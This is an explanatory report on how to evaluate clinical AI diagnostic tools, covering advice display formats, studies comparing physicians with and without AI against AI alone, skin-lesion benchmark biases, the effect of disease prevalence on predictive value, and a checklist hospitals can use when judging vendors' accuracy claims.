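For a classifier like the one for skin lesions, the best-supported choice is to show a probability for each possible diagnosis. Raters who saw these probabilities did clearly better than they had alone, and Yan and colleagues found a gain with the same display and a newer model. This evidence applies when a short list of diagnoses covers nearly everything the clinician will see, and the benefit is less certain for a tool that has to choose among hundreds of diseases.

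For treatment advice, a designer could show one recommendation and let the physician open the alternatives, as Sivaraman and colleagues propose. I hold this view tentatively, because the single recommendation was not significantly better than no AI and nobody has tested the combination. The case against showing only what to avoid is somewhat stronger, because that format did worst in the experiment and many of the physicians who saw it didn't want it.

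A hospital should not accept a heat map as a safeguard against wrong advice. The evidence for this is fairly good, because Jabbour and colleagues tested the safeguard directly in a large experiment. Written reasoning is worth showing if clinicians ignore good advice, but there is no good evidence that it helps them catch bad advice. Part of its benefit in the radiology experiment came from making GPT-4 more accurate, and a developer can get that part by having the model reason before it answers, without showing the reasoning.

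Case-specific warnings are promising, but before switching them on, a hospital should test them on correct as well as incorrect advice, mixed at close to the tool's real error rate. Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing the advice is reasonable where it takes only a few seconds, mainly because it leaves a record of their unaided judgment.

Many buyers can't redesign the screen, but they can ask the vendor whether its test results come from the display their clinicians will use. In the sepsis experiment, the same predictions led to optimal choices in 56.3% of decisions with one format and 42.9% with another, so a good result with one screen is weak evidence for a different one.

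## Comparing the assisted clinician with the AI alone

Hospitals usually test a tool by comparing clinicians who see its advice with clinicians who don't. This comparison can show whether the advice helps, but not whether the clinicians' decisions are any better than the advice itself. To answer both questions, researchers need results on the same cases from clinicians alone, clinicians with the AI, and the AI alone. Adding the AI's results takes almost no extra work, because researchers only have to score the advice that the clinicians saw.

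| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The clinician with AI does best | Each corrects some of the other's mistakes, so using both is the most accurate choice |
| The clinician with AI beats the clinician but not the AI | The advice is worth having, but clinicians turn down some right answers |
| The clinician with AI beats the AI but not the clinician | Clinicians catch many of the AI's mistakes, but would do better without it |
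| The clinician with AI does worst | Clinicians follow the AI mainly where it is wrong |

The comparison is fair only if the unaided clinician, the assisted clinician and the AI alone get the same information about the case, and the graders don't know whose answer they are reading. The name "AI alone" is slightly misleading, since a person still has to write up the case and word the question.

### Two trials with the same six vignettes

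*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary resources such as Google, and the other half had only the ordinary resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone three times on the same vignettes, and its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, although the confidence interval runs from 2 to 30.

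Each vignette is scored out of 19 points, of which 12 are for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses and only two are for the final diagnosis. A lead of 16 percentage points equals about three points. Some of that lead may reflect thoroughness, because a language model fills in every box and a physician with ten minutes per patient may not.

The physicians may have failed to benefit from such a good model because they read its answers and rejected them, or because they never got those answers. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians were not trained to use the chatbot and could use it however they liked. A physician who typed in one narrow question would not have seen anything like the answers that scored 92%.

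A second trial made sure physicians saw a full answer from the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same vignettes and scoring with 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. They instructed their version of GPT-4 to analyze the whole case, compare its diagnoses with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticize each diagnosis. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the physician did.

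Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract gives 90%, apparently the median of 89.5%, rounded), which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians. But this is weak evidence that they were equally good, because the AI's score comes from 30 answers to six vignettes and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points or more between the two groups of physicians. The assisted physicians could easily have been a few points worse than the AI.

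The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI second, not from a separate group, so some of their rise to 82% may be due to looking at the case again.

The scores of unaided physicians and of the AI alone hardly changed between the two trials, while assisted physicians' scores rose from 76% to between 82% and 85%. Everett and colleagues attribute this rise to the redesigned system. Their explanation is plausible and suggests that many physicians in the first trial had missed the model's best answers rather than rejected them. However, physicians in the second trial were also more familiar with generative AI. Only 8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the first trial.

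The assisted physicians didn't improve on every case. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry four of the 19 points, those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion raised their score afterwards in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The rises total 102 points and the falls 13.

The AI was also less independent when it responded after the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it wasn't. Lopez and colleagues found the same tendency in several models. This may be partly why physicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better on the diagnosis and next steps.

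### What the clinician adds and subtracts

The counts from the CORA study show what the physicians themselves contributed. CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions. The physicians kept their own right answer in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, which added 31 right answers to CORA's total. But they also ended up wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right, 61 of them because they turned down a correction and six because they abandoned an answer that CORA had confirmed. So

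644 + 31 − 67 = 608

or 82.6%, compared with CORA's 87.5%. The advice helped the physicians a lot, and the physicians made the final answers worse than the advice.

Automation bias looks less harmful when the assisted clinician is compared with the AI alone. A clinician who copies every answer, right or wrong, is exactly as accurate as the AI. Copying makes no use of what the clinician knows, but the assisted clinician can be less accurate than the AI only by rejecting correct answers.

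Several other experiments found the same order, though the gap between the assisted clinician and the AI is often tiny.

| Experiment | Clinician | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Yi and colleagues, senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 95% |
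| Yan and colleagues | 69% | 80% | 80.4% |
| Tschandl and colleagues | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% |

The sepsis experiment is an exception, because the software's advice was poor and left physicians plenty to correct.

The CORA counts also give a simple test of whether a clinician adds accuracy. In 219 decisions, either the physician or the AI was right, but not both. The AI was right in 171 of them, or 78%, so the physicians had to pick the right side more than 78% of the time to do better than the AI alone. They did so 64% of the time. Even catching all 48 of CORA's mistakes in these cases would not have been enough, because they lost 67 right answers by not accepting its corrections. To do better than the AI, they had to accept more of those corrections.

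### Microsoft's results in *Science*

That test gets harder as the AI improves. The gap between physicians and AI was much larger in a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The study tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, request information and weigh the evidence before settling on an answer. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency department admissions. Both the physicians and MAI-DxO started with a little information and had to ask for the rest. One AI supplied the details from the original record, and another graded the final diagnosis.

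| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), because its 21 physicians, who scored 20%, had no textbooks and no colleagues to ask. The published study partly addressed this by giving some physicians textbooks and online references. They scored 36% on the hard cases, while those without references scored 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). References therefore closed 14 points of the 61-point gap between unaided physicians and the AI. The study still had no teams of specialists, although a generalist who met one of these patients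 would normally refer them to specialists.

The published cases may also have been in a model's training data. Goh and colleagues avoided this problem by using unpublished vignettes. Memorization can't explain most of MAI-DxO's lead, because it did almost as well on the emergency records, which presumably weren't public. Somewhat oddly, physicians did better on these more typical cases while the AI did slightly worse. Memorization might have helped it somewhat with the published cases, or the diagnoses in the emergency records might be less reliable.

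Simulated cases leave out much of the work of diagnosis. The patient doesn't forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or look much sicker than the notes suggest. The record contains only what the original doctors noticed and tested. Every published case eventually ended in a diagnosis, whereas many people who see a generalist have something minor that goes away undiagnosed. The simulation also stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure treatment or recovery.

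An emergency department study of OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, came closer to practice by using real patients' records in the order the information had arrived. At check-in, the model gave an exact or close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). R&D World reports a smaller lead, between 2% and 10%, later in the visit. Both the model and the physicians worked from text. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out that clinicians normally also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues, so the physicians lacked some of the information they usually rely on.

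The MAI-DxO study reported no scores for physicians using the system, so it can't show how well they would perform with it. They would have a hard time improving on the AI's accuracy. If the AI and the physician made their mistakes independently on the hard cases, only the AI would be right in 53% of them and only the physician in 6%. A physician using the AI would then have to choose the correct diagnosis in about 90% of these disagreements to match it. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and physicians evaluate the same patients independently. As EconoTimes describes it, that study won't include physicians using the AI either.

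### The argument that physicians will hold better systems back

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued against keeping a physician in the loop in a *JAMA* essay in August 2026, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes. They argue that language models already surpass physicians at gathering information, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. They also argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it is better than the two together, and that a physician there to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to perform some, and maybe many, clinical tasks autonomously by 2030.

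A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that combining people with AI improved results when people outperformed the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone, or whichever of the two was better on its own.

The essay gives two reasons why this happens. First, people tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject find this, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Second, physicians who rely on AI may lose skill and so have less to contribute. The essay compares medicine with chess, where teams of humans and computers were once stronger than computers alone but had fallen behind by 2017.

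The table of experiments above mostly supports this argument. But the review of 52 studies supports a weaker claim than the essay makes, because a team that does no better than the AI may do just as well, as the skin raters nearly did. In that case, involving the physician takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. The meta-analysis supports the stronger claim, but most of its experiments may have had nothing to do with medicine, and an average over many tasks doesn't determine the result for one tool in one hospital.

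Distrust of algorithms is also only part of the explanation. It fits well with the dermatologists who accepted only 10% of the AI's corrections. But in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians followed the same advice about as often whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. They may instead give too little weight to anyone else's opinion. If distrust had been the main obstacle in the trial by Goh and colleagues, presenting the same kind of model better would probably not have closed so much of the gap.

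Chess is an imperfect comparison because both players see the whole board, while a patient's file leaves out some information about the patient. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI, for instance on cases with atypical features. Two of its authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

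### How a combination can beat both

In one result from the skin cancer experiment, people and AI together did better than the AI alone. On 600 images, individual raters were right 64.8% of the time and the AI 76.9%. Tschandl and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy by pooling the answers of several raters, and 81.0% by combining the pooled answers with the AI's probabilities.

That is a gain of about four points over the AI, or some 25 images. The paper calls the gain significant, but its p-value is for the combination against the pooled raters, not against the AI. The confidence interval for the combination, 78.2% to 83.9%, lies above the AI's score, which is encouraging, but the AI's score on 600 images is itself uncertain by about three points either way.

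The researchers combined the raters' answers with the AI's by calculation. Nobody in this analysis read the AI's advice and decided whether to follow it, so distrust and automation bias could not affect the result. Suppose the AI gives 45% for a mole and 40% for melanoma, while six of ten raters vote for melanoma and four for a mole. Averaging gives 50% for melanoma and 42.5% for a mole, so the raters' votes change the diagnosis from mole to melanoma. If the AI had given 95% for a mole, the same votes would have left "mole" well ahead. The raters' votes matter most when the AI is unsure, which is roughly when a sensible clinician would try to give their own opinion more weight.

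Clinics rarely have several dermatologists available to examine the same patch of skin because, as Tschandl and colleagues write, "raters cannot be cloned". A single clinician can still improve on the AI if the two fail on different kinds of case and the clinician can tell which kind they are looking at.

Take 100 photographs, of which 90 show ordinary lesions and ten show things the classifier never learned, such as scars.

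| | 90 ordinary photographs | 10 unusual photographs | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Clinician alone | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| AI on the ordinary ones, clinician on the unusual ones | 81 | 7 | 88 |

The clinician is 13 points less accurate than the AI overall but still adds five right answers by noticing when a photograph shows a scar. This doesn't require catching the AI's mistakes on ordinary lesions, where the AI is usually more accurate. If the clinician also overrules the AI on ordinary lesions and is wrong six times more often than right, the benefit is gone.

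A clinician and an AI together cannot be more accurate than the AI alone if the clinician is right only on cases that the AI also gets right. Before buying the AI, a hospital can check this by counting the cases in its own test that its clinicians got right and the AI got wrong. It can then see whether those cases share a recognizable feature.

Developers can also build the AI to complement its users. Everett and colleagues describe work by Wilder and colleagues (2020), who modelled where pathologists miss breast cancer in lymph nodes. They then trained the AI to be strongest there and to learn when to leave the decision to a person. A model trained this way might lead to better decisions than one trained for overall accuracy, even if it scores lower on its own.

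### Information outside the file, and responsibility

Clinicians often have information about a patient that the AI lacks. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's only input was the conversation between the physician and the simulated patient, who answered questions but volunteered nothing. The AI could suggest questions, but a detail such as a recent flight reached it only if the physician asked. Its accuracy therefore depended partly on the physician's questioning, and scoring its suggestions afterwards would not have measured what it could do alone.

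This is a weaker argument for keeping the clinician than it used to be, because AI systems can now ask the questions themselves. MAI-DxO does so in its simulation. The *JAMA* essay also cites a test of Google's system AMIE in 159 simulated consultations, in which physician raters judged its history-taking favourably in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for human physicians. The physicians being rated had to type to the patients in an unfamiliar chat window, which probably hurt their performance. The argument is stronger for what a clinician learns by touch or by watching someone walk into the room. A dermatologist can feel whether the patch on the shoulder is rough, look at the rest of the back, and notice that the patient seems worried about a different spot.

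To measure how much this information is worth, researchers would have to let clinicians examine real patients while the AI works from the file. Most of the experiments in the table gave the clinician only what the AI had, so they may underestimate what a clinician adds in practice.

Responsibility is another reason to keep clinicians involved, and it doesn't depend on who is more accurate. A patient who is harmed needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision making, and the American Medical Association takes a similar position. Everett and colleagues expect policies on human responsibility to shape how clinicians and AI divide the work, however capable AI becomes.

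But making physicians responsible for the final answer can reduce accuracy, and a hospital should know by how much. With CORA, physicians who had the final say gave about five fewer right answers per hundred than the tool alone. A physician who approves every answer unread avoids that loss but is responsible in name only. It may make more sense to hold clinicians responsible for deciding which patients the tool is suitable for, and for stepping in when they have information it lacks, than to expect them to second-guess it in every case.

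## Checking that test images resemble real patients

Clinicians need to know which patients a tool was tested on before they can decide which patients it suits. The skin classifier of Tschandl and colleagues diagnosed 80.3% of its test images correctly, but people had selected those images, cleaned them up and sorted them into seven diagnoses. Most of these steps make a classifier seem more accurate than it would be in a clinic.

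### How researchers assemble an image benchmark

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes the 10,015 images from which the classifier learned. They were collected over 20 years at a department in Vienna that monitors people at high risk of melanoma and at Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland. About four-fifths of the classifier's test images came from the same two places.

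The Queensland archive alone held 36,802 images with a matching tissue report. From the two archives, the researchers removed:

- lesions without any pigment, and lesions in the eye, under a nail or on a mucous membrane;
- diagnoses that did not fit one of the seven classes;
- lesions with an ambiguous tissue report, such as one that favoured a mole but could not rule out an early melanoma;
- images that were out of focus or had gel bubbles over the lesion.

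They also brightened underexposed images and corrected yellow or green tints. They left hairs in place, because clinicians see those too.

The seven classes covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions at the two sites, but a program with only seven possible answers is always wrong about the rest, and the benchmark doesn't measure these errors. The omission of lesions without pigment is a bigger problem, because they have more possible diagnoses and some are melanomas.

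The method of choosing reference diagnoses also excludes hard cases. If a benign lesion had not been removed or monitored over time, it usually got a reference diagnosis only if two of the researchers had independently made the same unequivocal benign diagnosis. This rule selects images that experts find easy, and these make up about a sixth of the test images.

These choices are sensible for training a program, since it would learn errors from wrong or doubtful labels. But it is a mistake to treat a score on such a collection as a forecast of how well the program will do in a clinic. According to the 2018 paper, earlier systems had done only moderately well in clinics after excellent results in experiments, because the range of training images was too narrow.

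### Putting the hard cases back

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 competition that included some of what the old benchmark had left out. Sixty-four teams submitted 129 image-only algorithms. The test used images from the old benchmark and others that the organizers had chosen from a Barcelona hospital to be closer to clinical reality. It also included diagnoses that were absent from the training images, which the algorithms were supposed to label "unknown".

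The best algorithm scored 82.0% on the old benchmark and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. These are balanced accuracies, meaning the average of the hit rates for each diagnosis. The median across all submissions shows roughly where the points went:

| Test images | Median balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 68% |
| Barcelona, familiar diagnoses only | 49% |
| Barcelona, with unfamiliar diagnoses | 42% |

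Most of the fall happened before any unfamiliar diagnosis was introduced. The teams had trained on other images from the same Barcelona hospital, so the new setting can't fully explain it. The Barcelona images were probably harder.

Algorithms recognized unfamiliar diagnoses as unknown only 6% of the time, compared with 26% for expert dermatologists, and the top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of them as malignant. In a clinic, that would lead to many needless biopsies. On most of the familiar diagnoses, though, the algorithms did better than the experts.

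These algorithms are old, but developers still make testing choices that flatter their results. Alptekin, Dalkilic and Isik (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, report a score of 0.91 on a test set that they split off from the competition's training images. On the official test set, their model's balanced accuracy was 0.65, even though they had left out the 2,047 images, a quarter of that set, with diagnoses that did not appear in the training images.

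The two scores measure slightly different things, since the 0.91 also accounts for false positives, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A more likely cause is that the researchers split their own data by image rather than by lesion, so photographs of the same mole could end up in both the training and test sets. The program could then score higher by recognizing moles from its training data.

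### Photographs that patients took themselves

Tschandl and colleagues also tried their classifier on photographs from 93 people in a trial of skin self-examination. All had at least two risk factors for skin cancer, such as fair skin or a family history of melanoma. Over three months they sent in 1,521 dermatoscope photographs of 596 spots. The reference diagnosis came from a dermatologist's in-person examination or, for removed spots, from the tissue. This time the researchers kept non-pigmented lesions, mucosal lesions and poor photographs.

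The paper reports that the classifier named the right diagnosis in 53.9% of "these images", against 76.2%. Both figures probably come from the patients' photographs, with the lower one for the kinds of image that the training data had left out, although the sentence can also be read as comparing all the patients' photographs with the benchmark. The stated sample of 1,430 images is about what remains of the 1,521 after the researchers dropped 38 spots without a usable diagnosis. The p-value also fits a comparison within that sample, and would have been far smaller if the benchmark's 1,400 or so images had been the other group.

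If so, the classifier did nearly as well on patients' ordinary photographs as on the benchmark, but scored 22 points lower on the images a benchmark excludes. Even the 76.2% is not much better than the roughly 73% that a program would have scored by answering "mole" every time, since 410 of the 558 spots with a usable diagnosis were moles.

The classifier did better at picking out people who needed to see a doctor. The researchers flagged a photograph if the predicted probability of malignancy was at least 17%, the raters' cut-off in the main experiment. A single flagged photograph was enough to flag both the lesion and the patient.

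| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 58.7% | 93.3% |
| Lesion | 81.1% | 88.3% |
| Patient | 95.2% | 59.2% |

All three rows describe the same predictions. The classifier has several chances to detect a cancer that was photographed more than once, and many chances to raise a false alarm in a healthy patient with many moles. If each healthy person had six harmless spots and errors were independent, 53% of them (1 − 0.883⁶) would be flagged. The actual figure was 41%, so some people apparently had several false alarms each. A vendor can report whichever row looks best, so a buyer should ask what the denominator is.

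The 95.2% matches 20 of 21 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 99%. A patient with cancer also counted as found even if the only flagged spot was harmless. That is acceptable when a full skin examination follows, but not when the tool is supposed to show the doctor what to cut out.

The study also had no melanomas. Of the 37 malignant lesions, 29 were in the category of actinic keratosis and early carcinoma, which some specialists regard as precursors of cancer rather than cancer. So the classifier mostly found the mildest kind of malignancy, and we don't know how many melanomas it would find in patients' own photographs.

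When the researchers tested whether the classifier's advice helps people diagnose these photographs, they again removed the kinds of image that the classifier had not been trained on. With the advice, beginners did as well as experts, but only on the remaining photographs.

### How common the disease is

A clinician who sees a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to have cancer. If a share p of all patients have it, then

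share of flagged patients with cancer = p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, with the sensitivity of 95.2% and the specificity of 59.2%.

| Share with cancer | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, without cancer | Share of flagged who have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (three of seven) | 408 | 233 | 64% |
| 20% | 190 | 326 | 37% |
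| 1% | 10 | 404 | 2% |

The first row uses the mix from the main skin experiment, where three of the seven equally common diagnoses were malignant. It only illustrates the effect of the mix, because those tests used single images rather than whole patients. Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm on a similar mix, in which four of every ten images showed a malignant lesion. The second row is close to the self-examination trial, in which about 23% of patients had a malignant lesion. The third could represent the users of an app that anyone can download.

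With the same tool and error rates, a flagged patient probably has cancer in the first setting and almost certainly doesn't in the third. A missing flag is more useful in the third setting, where about one in 1,200 unflagged patients would have cancer, compared with one in 100 patients before the test.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, but they may not be. People at low risk probably photograph different spots from people who have already had a melanoma removed.

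ISIC, an international group that collects skin images, published the rules for the 2018 competition that used this benchmark. The rules gave each diagnosis the same weight, however common it was. Otherwise, a program could have scored well by recognizing moles and little else. The score therefore measures skill across diagnoses, and a clinic can't use it to predict how many of its own patients will get the right answer.

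The mix of diseases affects measured accuracy in naming a diagnosis as well as in detecting cancer. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a model developed on telemedicine cases with 2,500 new cases from 22 clinics near San Francisco. The model's top three diagnoses included the right condition in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the development data, these figures rose to 84% and 79%. Dermatologists' results changed by only two points. A clinic could therefore measure 74% top-three accuracy for a model whose vendor correctly reports 84%, because the two tested it on different mixes of conditions.

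Rikhye and colleagues found that recalibrating the existing model can close part of such a gap without new training images. A simple kind of recalibration multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by the ratio of its local frequency to the frequency the model assumes. The patch on the shoulder had probabilities of 62% for melanoma and 27% for a mole. If those figures assume that the two are equally common, then in a clinic that sees 50 moles for every melanoma, the odds of a mole against melanoma become 1,350 (27 × 50) to 62. Ignoring the other diagnoses, the chance of melanoma falls to about 4%. A clinician who takes a biopsy at any risk above 5% would biopsy the patch based on the original 62% but not after recalibration.

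### Rare and atypical lesions

In June 2026, Anriot and colleagues published a comparison of clinicians and AI in *JAMA Dermatology* that deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Luc Thomas, one of the researchers, says his group thought earlier contests were rather unfair to humans because they did not resemble a consultation. The group therefore gave the AI systems an exam it already had for students, which included pigmented and non-pigmented growths and very rare cancers such as Merkel cell tumours.

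According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians took the test 1,092 times between March 2023 and August 2025. The 1,117 cases included the patient's details, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermatoscope image. Image quality varied as it does in practice, and the diagnoses fell into nine categories.

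| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with less than a year of dermatoscope experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with the dermatoscope image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with more than ten years of experience | 74.2% |

The simple 2020 classifier outperformed most human raters on the older benchmark, but in this test even beginners did slightly better than the older kind of network. PanDerm, a much stronger model, scored 72.2% in this test, compared with an average hit rate of 80.4% on the benchmark's seven diagnoses. This test was also harder because it had nine categories instead of seven, so the difficult cases may not account for the whole difference.

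PanDerm performed worse when given more information. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because the model had learned from close-up photographs, while the test contained more distant and complicated ones. The malignant lesions PanDerm missed also seemed to be disproportionately on the hands and feet, perhaps because public training collections contain few melanomas from those areas. HAM10000, for example, left out lesions under the nails.

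The ranking changes if the question is only whether a lesion is benign or malignant. PanDerm with the dermatoscope image had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, against 0.65 for physicians, and it correctly identified 94% of benign lesions, against 65% for physicians. If balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as it usually is, PanDerm detected about 70% of cancers and the average physician about 65%. Only the most experienced physicians were clearly better than PanDerm at finding cancers, but they also raised more false alarms.

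This test is more realistic than the benchmark, but it is still an examination. Most of the physicians were French, most patients were of European origin, and few had darker skin. The physicians and the AI worked separately, so the study doesn't show how well either would do with the other's help.

### The certified software that saved time

Written cases need the same scrutiny as images. ALLIANCE, a randomized trial that Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted as a preprint on medRxiv in 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that answers from medical sources. The model has been certified in Europe as a medical product since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three vignettes taken from published case reports. The patients had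 Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever, which are all rare.

The physicians first answered without help. Half of them could then use Prof. Valmed. The others could use anything except language models, according to the registry entry on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports the change in accuracy.

| | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary resources |
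|---|---|---|
| Most likely diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Most likely diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The percentages fit 42 physicians in one group and 40 in the other, with right answers rising from 28 to 42 in both. So the software helped physicians improve on their first answers about as much as searching in the usual way did, and took less than half the time. The ten-point difference in the top three could easily be due to chance.

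The trial collected so few answers that it could have missed a real difference in accuracy. Even before accounting for each physician answering three times, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of the most likely diagnosis runs from roughly 13 percentage points worse to 10 points better.

The sample of three vignettes is even more limited than the sample of 82 physicians. On its own, Prof. Valmed was right 33.3% of the time, the same score a program would get by always solving one of the three cases and never the other two. Three other diseases might have given quite a different result. In Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, the same software put the right diagnosis first in 23.3% of 60 vignettes, most of them from journals.

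It is hard to tell whether the selection of cases made the software look better or worse overall. Rare diseases probably made it look worse than it would with everyday cases. But the case reports were public, so the model may have been trained on them, and every vignette had a definite answer. The time saving may also be smaller in practice, where someone has to type in the patient's history first.

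Physicians using Prof. Valmed became more confident than their results justified. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. The tool's certificate may add to such trust, but Kremer and colleagues explain that certification covers risk management, traceability and quality control, and is not primarily meant to ensure the best performance.

### A checklist for benchmark claims

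A hospital can put four questions to any claim about a tool's accuracy.

1. **Whom did the researchers exclude?** Look for the number of cases at every step, from all patients who came in to those in the analysis. If blurred images, unclear diagnoses or rare diseases dropped out, the hospital needs a separate result for them. An average over the remaining cases can hide a weakness, as it did with the sepsis software that lost its advantage in complex cases.
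2. **What counted as the truth?** Tissue is usually the best answer for a suspicious lesion, but a test that contains only lesions with tissue leaves out everything that looked harmless. If the truth is what two experts agreed on at a glance, the test contains the cases that experts find easy.
3. **How common was the disease?** Ask for sensitivity and specificity, and put the hospital's own share of patients with the disease into the formula above. A single figure for overall accuracy isn't enough to do this.
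4. **Did the clinicians know it was a test?** People may decide differently when no patient can come to harm.

Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 physicians images of lesions that they had examined and treated months earlier, without telling them so, and added the classifier's probabilities. The physicians switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and the share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. The switches might have avoided needless operations, but the AI may not have caused all of them. The physicians had made the first decision with a patient in front of them and the second on a screen, and nobody reconsidered the cases without the AI. Some switches may have happened because no patient could be harmed by waiting.

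The best check is to run the tool on the hospital's own patients in the order they arrive, without showing clinicians its output. If 1% of them have cancer, it takes about 2,000 patients to include 20 cancers, which still leaves the sensitivity uncertain by ten percentage points or more. But a few hundred consecutive patients are enough for a fair estimate of specificity. A hospital can combine that estimate with sensitivity measured on stored images of cancers, provided it includes the small, pale and badly photographed ones.

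## Running trials that measure patient outcomes

A hospital can learn how often a tool is right by running it on the hospital's own patients without showing clinicians the advice. Showing clinicians the advice would improve patients' health only if several other things also went well, so the hospital can't learn from this test whether patients would benefit.

When a classifier correctly ranks melanoma as the most likely diagnosis for a patch on a patient's shoulder, the patient benefits only if the clinician believes it and arranges surgery, the patient attends, and the operation happens early enough to make a difference. A reader study counts the correct diagnosis as a success whether or not any of this happens.

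Process measures, such as diagnostic errors, the quality of notes and the choice of drugs, describe the care a patient receives. Patient outcomes are what happens to the patient, such as recovery, later cancer or death. Process measures change sooner and usually take far fewer patients to study. Researchers at a chain of Kenyan clinics used both kinds of measure in two studies of the same software.

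### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care. Penda's AI Consult software sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o, now an old language model, whenever the officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a window they must acknowledge before continuing. An earlier version, which gave advice only when someone clicked a button, reached about 60% of visits.

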